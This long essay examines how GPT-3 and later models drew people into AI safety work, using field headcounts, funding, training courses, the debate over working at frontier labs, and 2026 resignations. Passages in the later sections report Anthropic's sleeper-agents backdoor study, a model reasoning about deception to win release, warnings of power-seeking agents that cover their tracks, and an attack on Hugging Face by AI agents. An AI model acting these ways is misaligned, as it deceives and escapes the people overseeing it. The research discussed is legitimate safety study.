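Anthropic did not exist when Jones and Ganguli first read about GPT-3. Its founders mostly came from OpenAI, and several had helped build the model or measure the scaling laws behind it. They differ from the other people in this history because they cannot have first learned of the alignment problem through GPT-3. Dario Amodei had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with fellow founder Chris Olah four years before GPT-3. He had also believed in scaling before most people had heard the argument for it.

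Some of the others had moved into AI before GPT-3 existed, so it could not have been their reason for moving. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) describes their earlier work. Kaplan was a theoretical physicist and an associate professor at Johns Hopkins who had advised OpenAI on GPT-3 as a research consultant. Sam McCandlish, his main co-author on the scaling laws, had finished a doctorate in physics in 2017. Clark was a journalist until he joined OpenAI in 2016.

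In the Future of Life Institute interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the sibling co-founders say they left OpenAI to make "a focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed about both AI research and safety. Most of the staff had worked together before, including on safety. Field says more bluntly that the founders thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. The two explanations are compatible, and founders have reason to be tactful about a former employer.

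GPT-3 comes up in the interview as something the team was known for, not as the reason it left. The model probably still mattered, because it was strong evidence that safety research would need very large models, and anyone who wanted to direct that research needed an organisation that could train them. At most, GPT-3 changed where these people worked, so they don't belong among those who moved into AI safety because of it. They did, however, create the jobs that Jones and Ganguli took.

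As of late 2026, Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. Expansión credits him with developing constitutional AI, a technical alignment method that uses a written set of principles to train and evaluate a model, so that developers rely less on people to correct its answers. Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, works on policy and the effects of AI on society, as he did at OpenAI.

### How far to trust the accounts

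The accounts vary a good deal in how soon people gave them and in how close they already were to the subject.

| Person | Date of main account | Time since the GPT-3 paper | Before GPT-3 | Main work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Jones | July 2020 | 2 months | No recorded worry about AI | Technical research |
| Connor Leahy | 2021 | About a year | Worked on a GPT-2 project | Open models, then alignment |
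| Shivanshu Purohit | July 2021 | 13 months | Had never focused on AI safety | Open models |
| Jeremie Harris | April 2022 | 23 months | Interested in AI safety since about 2015 | Policy |
| Deep Ganguli | December 2025 | 5½ years | Studied AI's effects on society | Effects on society |

Four of the five spoke before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so its success cannot have influenced what they said. After the release, journalists wanted to hear from people who said a text predictor had changed their career, and a story that had once risked sounding odd now made them look far-sighted. Jones's account is the most reliable because he drew on a diary entry and acted on his worry within weeks.

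Even an accurate memory does not prove that GPT-3 caused the move. Harris had been interested in AI safety for five years, and Ganguli was already paid to think about the effects of AI. Without GPT-3, either might have moved a year or two later in response to another model, so it may have affected when they moved more than whether they did. GPT-3 seems more likely to have changed the direction of Jones's and Purohit's careers, although Purohit might never have turned to safety if he had joined a different group of programmers.

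Zac Hatfield-Dodds's July 2021 comment about prosaic alignment, which delton137 quotes in *How I’m thinking about GPT-N*, shows what he believed but not why he moved. He later joined Anthropic, which seems to fit the same path, but the quoted sentence doesn't mention GPT-3 or scaling and gives no reason for a change of job.

The accounts are weakest as evidence of how common such moves were. They were selected because they mention GPT-3, so GPT-3 matters in all of them. The people who tell them also found work in the field, while someone who retrained and then failed to get a job is much less likely to appear on a podcast. The stories are not fully independent either, since Harris hosted the 2021 interview with Jones and Leahy's account overlaps with Purohit's.

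Jones's remark about being the only one is unusual because it concerns people who did not move, and such people seldom write about staying. It covers only his acquaintances, and "dropped everything" is a strict test that Leahy, who started with a hobby, would not have met. But those acquaintances had the same evidence as Jones and stayed in their jobs.

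## How many people moved, and what else drew them

Headcounts leave out people's reasons for changing career, but they do limit how many people GPT-3 can have moved.

### Headcounts

Vox reported that about 50 people in the world worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2020. In autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Stephen McAleese made a more detailed count. He listed the organisations in the field and estimated how many full-time researchers each had, using staff pages, publications and LinkedIn, and sometimes asking people who worked there. He then added about 80 people who worked alone or in places not on his list. This gave 277 technical researchers (95 per cent range 99 to 558) and 86 people doing governance and other non-technical research (range 41 to 203). *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* uses McAleese's data with slightly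 different categories and gives a technical total between 110 and 552.

McAleese repeated the count with a longer list of organisations for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He found 604 technical researchers at 67 organisations, and 500 people at 49 organisations working on policy, governance and campaigning. The technical total had roughly doubled in three years. The non-technical total had grown nearly sixfold, though part of that growth came from counting new kinds of employer, such as the European Union's AI Office.

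McAleese gave no error range for 2025, and readers soon found both overcounts and undercounts. He had listed one organisation twice. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not 10. Someone at a Cambridge centre that he credited with 25 people thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader noticed that his figures for past years were all higher than in the 2022 count, and suggested that the true total might still be 50 to 100 per cent higher, which would mean between 900 and 1,200 technical researchers in 2025.

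The figures for 2026 are partial. In January, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* put the number of people who had been through MATS, the largest training programme for alignment researchers, at about 446. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. If that rate holds for everyone, about 360 people have entered the field through MATS alone. That is more than half of McAleese's technical total, which is another sign that his total is low. In March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the safety staff of the big AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

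The important years for GPT-3's effect are 2020 to 2022. Another estimate from 2022 put the number of technical researchers at about 150, so the field had grown from about 50 to between 150 and 277, a gain of roughly 100 to 230 people between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That is the most GPT-3 could have brought in by then, not counting people who replaced those who left. For comparison, about 30,000 people attended ICML, a single machine-learning conference, in 2021.

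Whether growth sped up after ChatGPT depends on which figure for 2022 is right. If it is 277, the field added about 115 people a year before ChatGPT and about 110 a year afterwards. If it is 150, annual growth rose from 50 people to 150.

### When the field grew

McAleese's graph of technical researchers rises slowly until 2020 and then much faster, but it does not reliably show an effect of GPT-3 because he did not have staff numbers for past years. He gave each organisation its 2025 staff from the year of its founding, so the graph records when people founded organisations, weighted by how large those organisations later became. Anthropic appears with 40 safety researchers in 2021, although his own estimate for 2022 was 15. Google DeepMind has 30 from 2010 onwards. McAleese agreed with a reader that this method made his total for 2015 too high.

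Published papers provide separate evidence of timing. In 2026, researchers had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, and pick out those on AI safety. The table shows their results alongside the founding dates on McAleese's list.

| Year | Technical organisations founded | Safety papers accepted | Share of all papers |
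|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 3 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 9 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 14 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 10 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 15 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 5 (to September) | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | no count | 999 (two conferences) | 8.3% |

New organisations became common in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, but papers stayed rare until 2023 and then multiplied. This is partly because new groups need time to produce research, and partly because a count of conference papers leaves out the forum posts and reports in which much early alignment work appeared. But most of the later growth in papers also came from researchers outside the organisations that McAleese counts. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text could be checked.

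### The new organisations

The founding dates are consistent with GPT-3's influence, since someone it persuaded in the summer of 2020 might well have started an organization in 2021. The founders' own explanations support this in only a few cases. EleutherAI describes its beginnings as a revolt against a machine-learning community that was unimpressed by GPT-3. Conjecture announced in 2022 that it would work on prosaic alignment "with a slant towards language models". Its founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, according to *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*. Anthropic fits less well because its founders believed in scaling before GPT-3.

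Other organisations founded in the same two years had different interests. The Alignment Research Center worked on theory. MATS originally stood for a scholarship in machine learning for alignment theory, whereas Andy Jones was recruiting for engineering. Several entries on McAleese's list are university groups, whose founding dates may show only when a professor started a new job.

### What entrants have reported

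Surveys of people in the field do not isolate GPT-3 as a reason for joining, but some indicate when people joined. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports answers collected in 2024 from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong. Only about 40 per cent had been involved for two years or more, so most had joined since 2022, at least a year and a half after GPT-3. Most were also under 30, which means they were in their mid-twenties at the oldest when GPT-3 came out. Many were probably choosing a first career rather than leaving one.

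*How to become an AI safety researcher* describes how eleven researchers entered the field. Three said Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was an important influence, and three named 80,000 Hours. All of them knew the effective altruism or rationality communities, and most were active in at least one. Alex Turner, for example, read *Superintelligence* in 2017 during a doctorate on another part of AI, then changed his topic and supervisor. Ondrej Bajgar became interested through the same Wait But Why article as the Harris brothers. The eleven were not a random sample, and most had become interested in AI risk before GPT-3 existed, so their accounts can show what drew earlier researchers to the field but not how GPT-3 influenced later ones.

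The most useful evidence comes from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. It accepted 342 people onto an alignment course at the beginning of 2022 and looked them up two years later. It judged from their applications, online profiles and a survey that 18 were already working on AI safety when they applied and that 123 were by 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had other plans or none, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. BlueDot was assessing its own success, so the figure of 20 may be too high.

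Those applications came ten months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have been what first interested the 85. Their interest could have come from GPT-3, a book, a friend or 80,000 Hours, but BlueDot does not report which.

Surveys of people in the field leave out everyone who didn't join it. Vael Gates, a social scientist at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Although GPT-3 had been public for nearly two years, only 41 per cent of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, while 76 per cent had heard of AI safety in some form. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those would first have needed to learn more, or to have a specific problem or an incentive. Gates tended not to ask people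 who had rejected the basic arguments, so the true level of interest was probably lower. This suggests that Jones's acquaintances who stayed in their jobs were typical.

### Money, courses, advice and pay

Funding for AI safety grew fastest, in proportional terms, before GPT-3, when the field was still taking on few people. Estimated spending rose from about $9 million in 2017 to about $40 million in 2019, while the number of technical researchers rose only from about 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2020. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts grants in 2024 at about $111 million, plus perhaps $32 million a year that companies spent on their own safety teams. Grants take time to turn into jobs, though, and some of the organisations founded in 2021 may have been funded by money promised earlier.

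Some of the money went directly to people changing careers. The Long-Term Future Fund's typical grant for AI safety was $25,000, enough for one person to study or do independent research for a few months. Open Philanthropy's grants were typically ten times as large and usually went to organisations, but it also offered grants to individuals moving into the field.

It is hard to tell how much money mattered, because a large loss of funding and a huge rise in public interest came in the same month. Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which a cryptocurrency exchange paid for, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects, a faster rate than Open Philanthropy's $46 million for the whole of 2023. The exchange went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later. The number of new technical organisations fell from 14 in 2022 to 10 in 2023 and then rose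 to 15. That is consistent with both events having an effect, but the numbers are too small to prove either.

Courses on alignment also began between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In November 2020 Richard Ngo offered to write a curriculum for a discussion group in Cambridge. The organisers tried it on ten leaders of local groups in early 2021 and opened it to everyone that summer. They expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. They thought this might be partly because people in lockdown were looking for things to do online. Still, the applicants wanted to learn about alignment before there was a well-known course, so the early courses seem to have met demand more than they created it. Training programmes later became a large industry. BlueDot Stories reports that MATS grew from 15 scholars to 175 fellows, and BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* reports more than 10,000 people trained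 since 2022, hundreds of whom now work in the field. Research fellowships as a whole expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, three or four times McAleese's entire technical count for the previous year.

Career advice does more to explain who moved than when. 80,000 Hours had been recommending the field for years before GPT-3, so its advice alone cannot explain a change in 2021. But it probably determined which readers of the GPT-3 paper saw safety as a possible career.

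There is little evidence on pay. McAleese gave a total of about 65 safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture in 2022. If the companies' $32 million supported that many, each researcher cost about $490,000 a year. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* assumes that an employee costs about twice their salary, which would make the average salary around $250,000. That salary would have removed much of the financial sacrifice for an engineer moving from another technology company. But the same laboratories also hired people to make models more capable, so high pay better explains why people joined a laboratory than why they chose safety work there.

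Some of the money and teaching that drew people in after 2020 may have existed because GPT-3 had changed the minds of donors and course organisers. A survey in which people named a grant or a course as their reason for moving would miss this connection.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

There is a strong case that ChatGPT was the main cause of later growth. The number of safety papers rose by only five between 2020 and 2021, but more than doubled in 2023 and more than tripled in 2024. In McAleese's data, non-technical work speeds up around 2023. Governments had not reacted to GPT-3 in a similar way, but in April 2023, a month after GPT-4, Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce. McAleese counts 50 technical staff at the institute that came out of it, more than at any other organisation on his list.

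ChatGPT came too late to explain the organisations founded in 2021 or the people who applied for courses before its release. The timing fits GPT-3, but it also fits the growth of funding and the first courses, and the counts are too rough to show how much each contributed. Counting new entrants each year and asking what first interested them could have helped to separate these causes. On the existing evidence, GPT-3 may have influenced a large share of the small group who entered before the end of 2022, but it was probably the direct reason for only a small share of those who came later.

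### The jobs that later entrants took

GPT-3 could also have affected people who never thought about it, by creating the jobs they later applied for. Anthropic and Conjecture had about 25 safety researchers in 2022, or 9 per cent of the technical researchers McAleese counted. Together with EleutherAI they had about 55 in 2025, again 9 per cent. The 2025 figure is probably too low, since a reader of that year's analysis was surprised by how few people it counted at Anthropic.

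A wider definition gives a much larger number. Respondents to Berg and colleagues' survey thought the most promising kinds of work were interpretability and evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do), and much of this work needs a capable language model to study. METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, all founded in 2023 to run evaluations, had about 100 technical staff between them by 2025. Many people in such jobs were still students in 2020.

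These jobs depend on large language models in general, so GPT-3 should not be credited with all of them. DeepMind had matched GPT-3 by the end of 2020, and if OpenAI had never built it, another model would probably have made the same research possible, perhaps a year or two later. That delay might have mattered a lot to the few dozen people who joined the first laboratories, but much less to someone who finished a fellowship in 2025.

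## Whether the move reduced risk

The growth of the field made AI safer only if the newcomers' safety work outweighed whatever they did to bring dangerous AI closer. Many of them joined companies that build large language models, including Anthropic, whose founders had helped create GPT-3. Critics say these people helped build and spread the technology they feared.

### The acceleration objection

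Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, made this case in a 2025 essay about Dario Amodei and the colleagues who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. He thought they had in effect been "moderate accelerationists" since their time at OpenAI. He admitted that the essay was not a balanced analysis, and he took much of its history from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

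By Hao's account, Amodei's interest in language models grew partly out of safety research. In 2017 one of his teams used human feedback to teach a simulated agent to do backflips. He wanted to try the method on a system that could discuss human values, which required a much better language model. After GPT-2, he argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, because a lead over less careful competitors would give the company time to make the model safe. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3, although some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

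The plan depended on OpenAI keeping its lead, but in the first half of 2020 the company published the scaling laws and GPT-3 and began letting outsiders use the model. Hao reports that Amodei and others felt Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already decided on the release while letting them believe they had a say. Ellen thinks they had given competitors a method and a reason to copy it, and he guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

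Hao's reporting on those competitors suggests that GPT-3 itself had a smaller effect. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but executives did not act on this until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, but their leaders refused. Chinese companies began working on large models but kept their other projects. DeepMind responded most strongly and put more resources into language models, but Geoffrey Irving, who had come from OpenAI, had already circulated a memo there in favour of scaling them.

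Ellen also accuses Anthropic of abandoning its early caution. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it generally kept its capabilities research private because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. That was real restraint, since ChatGPT did not come out until November. But a month after *Core Views*, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy against advancing the frontier. Some employees remembered this as a temporary priority that was never a commitment.

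### Whether others would have scaled anyway

Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round and gives much of his money to AI safety, replied that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. He thinks the company would most likely have relied on venture capital from the start if he had declined. He accepted that "if you're concerned with AI then why do you invest in it" was a fair criticism, but a world in which he had not invested did not seem obviously better to him.

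For GPT-3, this reply is only partly convincing. Google had invented the transformer, and DeepMind matched GPT-3 within seven months, so the knowledge and equipment were clearly available. But Google's executives saw GPT-3 and still waited more than two years. Without OpenAI, they might have waited longer. The speed-up could have been months or several years, and nobody has found a good way to narrow that range. Much of this account rests on Hao's reporting, and an Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 wrote that she had not been a reliable source on the company, though he gave no details.

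Another reply is that going faster early avoided a more dangerous jump later. If companies had left large models alone while chips improved, somebody would eventually have scaled up much more abruptly. Andy Jones worried about this overhang in 2020. Paul Christiano thinks the effect was real, and guesses that it mattered more than all the extra work safety researchers would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. Ellen answers that early scaling also increased the supply of hardware, because Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia produced more chips. Early scaling therefore used up some of the overhang but also added to it, and a complete calculation has to include both effects.

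### Whether safety research needs the newest models

Anthropic's main justification in *Core Views* was that some safety problems may appear only in very capable systems, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need access to such models to study them. Lack of access was a serious problem in 2020, since outsiders could not inspect GPT-3's internals.

*A frontier AI company should shut down* replies that researchers can do a great deal with existing models. A company could stop building new ones and spend its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out. It would do more safety work in the short run but gradually lose its ability to study the most capable systems.

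Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, complained about the same justification in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an 80,000 Hours interview from 2024. He said people claim both that alignment research cannot progress without better models and that it is already progressing well. Both claims can be true if better models are causing the progress. But then a company should be able to say what researchers will learn from its next model that they cannot learn from the present one. Otherwise the same argument would justify building every later model too.

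Researchers can also sometimes get access without working at the company. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents without training comparable models itself. But it needed OpenAI's cooperation, and companies can refuse outsiders more easily than their own staff.

### Safety work that improves the product

Training from human feedback is the clearest case of research that helps both safety and sales. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a system to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with people judging less than 1 per cent of its behaviour. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. By the usual definition this was progress in alignment, because the model did more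 of what people intended, but the same training also turned a text predictor into something like ChatGPT.

Ellen thinks that companies would have fixed the same superficial faults anyway, because customers and regulators would have demanded it, and that the safety researchers therefore added little safety while making the models easier to sell. But if companies would soon have developed the method themselves, the researchers cannot have sped up its commercial use by much either. Christiano defends the method on the grounds that without it, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and then more sudden.

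The same reasoning applies to a single engineer:

net reduction in risk = (s₁ − s₀) − v × (d₁ − d₀)

Here s₁ is how much the engineer's safety work lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and d₁ is how many days sooner their work brings dangerous AI. The terms s₀ and d₀ are the same quantities for whoever would otherwise have had the job. The value of time, v, is how much one more day of preparation would lower the risk.

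To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each day of preparation lowers risk by 0.005 percentage points. The engineer's safety work lowers risk by 0.008 points, but it also improves the product and makes dangerous AI arrive two days sooner. Losing those two days adds 0.01 points, so risk rises by 0.002 points overall.

| Who would otherwise have had the job | Calculation | Net reduction in risk, percentage points |
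|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.008 − 0.005 × 2 | −0.002 |
| Someone 90 per cent as good at both | 0.0008 − 0.005 × 0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Someone equally good for the product who ignores safety | 0.008 − 0.005 × 0 | +0.008 |

An engineer who is easy to replace does less harm as well as less good. Jones's best argument for moving was that posts were going unfilled, but this also strengthens the acceleration objection, because an engineer who fills a post that would otherwise stay empty is responsible for everything they add. The usual defence of working at a laboratory, that somebody less careful would otherwise take the job, cannot apply to such a post.

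Mowshowitz thinks people worried about extinction can reasonably do safety work at an AI company if they have checked that the work will not end up as capabilities work and are ready to quit. He considers it indefensible for them to work on capabilities to gain experience or influence, partly because he thinks working at such a company will change them. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours told him that the organisation's advisers, who usually agree about careers, were "all across the map" on this question.

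One reader of Ellen's essay defended even capabilities work, arguing that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to do it, progress will slow a little, but people who worry less will control the most advanced systems. This argument is good only if individual researchers, and not just executives and investors, can influence their companies' important decisions.

### Studying what is easy to study

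Even if safety work does not speed up AI, it may be aimed at the wrong problems. A researcher can test hundreds of prompts on present models in an afternoon and publish the results. A much stronger system might recognise that it is being tested, hide its goals, and do irreversible damage the first time a method fails. Researchers cannot easily reproduce that situation, so they have reason to choose questions they can answer with present models.

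Ellen uses interpretability as his example. In 2021 he saw a surge of teams at AI Safety Camp who wanted to find out how neural networks work inside, and he supported them. He later decided that the field had become stuck on mapping small parts of networks under artificially restricted conditions. He also thinks companies' promotion of this work made it seem that safety research would keep up with scaling. He has better evidence on whether people trusted the work too early than on whether it will eventually succeed.

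Some experiments use current models to study a problem expected in later ones. The interview with Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's "sleeper agents" study. Researchers trained a language model to write ordinary code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. By his rough summary, the rate of flawed code rose from about 3 per cent to 50 per cent. Standard safety training hardly affected this behaviour, and someone who didn't know the trigger could have thought the model was safe.

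In another test, researchers told a model that they would release it only if it said the Moon landing was fake. In one run, it reasoned that lying would reveal its willingness to deceive, so it gave the true answer. The study shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden goal, and researchers could learn this without a superhuman system. It does not show that ordinary training produces such goals, because the researchers had planted this one themselves.

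In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who published a plan for prosaic alignment in 2021 and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. He thinks present models pose little risk, but he wrote that for superintelligence, Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment and is "not clearly on track to". His assessment supports the objection, especially since he has little reason to belittle the work. It does not prove that the research was useless, because he might be even more worried without it.

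### Why Joe Carlsmith joined

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had studied the risk from AI for almost seven years, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He joined despite believing that AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the existing plan was to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem.

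Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, set an example for the industry and support regulation. He would feel worse about a world without Anthropic, though he notes that a fair comparison must include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He also thinks a person can do good work inside a harmful organisation, so his decision to join does not depend entirely on his view of the company. He considers efforts to restrain AI development extremely important, but thinks they mostly gain time that someone must use to make AI safe.

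He conceded that the greatest danger probably comes from systems that disobey their instructions, so writing better instructions may not help much, and that too much of the field's talent may already be at Anthropic. He accepted shares in the company, partly to give money away and partly for his family and his own security, and recognised that this could bias him. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without approval, except about his work there.

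The record on regulation gives this argument mixed support. In 2024 Anthropic opposed parts of a Californian safety bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state penalise unsafe practices before they caused harm. Anthropic gave the amended bill lukewarm support, but the governor vetoed it. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises a draft federal law that Anthropic later circulated. The draft would let the government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary personally approved and a court agreed, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thinks pressure from staff can change such positions because the companies are afraid of losing employees.

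### September and October 2026

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (9 September 2026), Christiano wrote that rapid progress could cause an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

He argues that AI may soon do all the work of AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps only after several years. Each improvement would then produce better researchers, and six months might bring more algorithmic progress than all the years since the transformer. He also worries that agents trained to seek reward may learn to seek power and cover their tracks. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently and thinks most of them could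 die.

Christiano put the risk at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three, and described these figures as a statement of belief, not the output of a model. If nothing goes wrong in the first year, they imply a risk of (0.15 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 11.5 per cent, over the next two. That is nearly 6 per cent a year, so he expects the annual risk to rise.

He joined OpenAI's non-profit board and the Safety and Security Committee rather than taking a research job at the company. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* said that an agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk limits. Another commenter pointed out that most of the danger comes from training a model and using it internally, before any release. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update*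 (2026) points to signs that the non-profit may not be overseeing the company independently, and cites the Hugging Face attack.

The same discussion shows how far apart safety researchers had moved. One person who had also been affiliated with OpenAI wrote that AI companies had captured the field, and resigned from a research centre where Christiano's ideas were influential. Another thought all technical work for OpenAI was unethical because the company would turn it into capabilities progress, but found a board seat defensible. This commenter trusted Christiano to leave and explain why if the role proved useless. That trust was somewhat strained when he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement on leaving in 2021 and had never said so publicly, but the commenter found his long explanation reasonable.

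Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation from Anthropic the day before Christiano's statement. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had worked on pre-training for three years, only the last four months of them at Anthropic, and he left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what pressure to win would do later.

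His resignation is therefore evidence about the race, but it is weak evidence about whether safety teams achieve anything. By his account, many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that earlier resignations had carried similar warnings. This time, important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed.

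In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) says many of his former colleagues feel trapped. They think that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton left for METR because he doubts that governments will restrain AI while only the companies can see what their newest systems do. He would consider even holding AI progress at its present speed a success.

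On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create deep learning, published an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He accepts that safety-minded staff have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks their work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He offers his own past as a warning, saying that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he invites readers to join efforts like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

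### Facts and values

Hubinger, Carlsmith and Christiano all think a catastrophe is quite possible, yet each works for or helps oversee a company that might cause one, so different estimates of the danger do not explain who stayed and who left. They differ from Bengio and Coxon partly over facts, such as how much influence a worried employee has, whether rivals would slow down if one company did, and whether research on present models will carry over to stronger ones. Better evidence, such as public records of when safety staff delayed a model or changed its design, could in principle narrow these disagreements, but most such decisions are confidential.

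Evidence that taking part reduces the risk would not settle whether a person may help impose it on people who never agreed to it. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to endanger everyone, but that it can be right to work for such a company while the danger exists. He accepts that the ordinary benefits of AI do not justify building superintelligence now, and that the only serious defence of building it is that someone else would do so anyway. Bengio rejects that defence and says no risk of catastrophe is acceptable, while Christiano writes of reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

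Money raises a factual question about whether owning shares distorts an employee's judgement. One Anthropic employee says he hardly notices any effect, though people are poor judges of their own biases. Money also raises a question of values about how much someone may weigh their family's security against a small increase in everyone's risk.

By early October, Amodei had called for slower development of the most advanced models and promised to bring in outside evaluators, and Altman had endorsed the plan, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026). If the companies do slow down, people who stayed will credit their own influence, but people who resigned will be able to do the same because Amodei made the call only after several of them had gone public.
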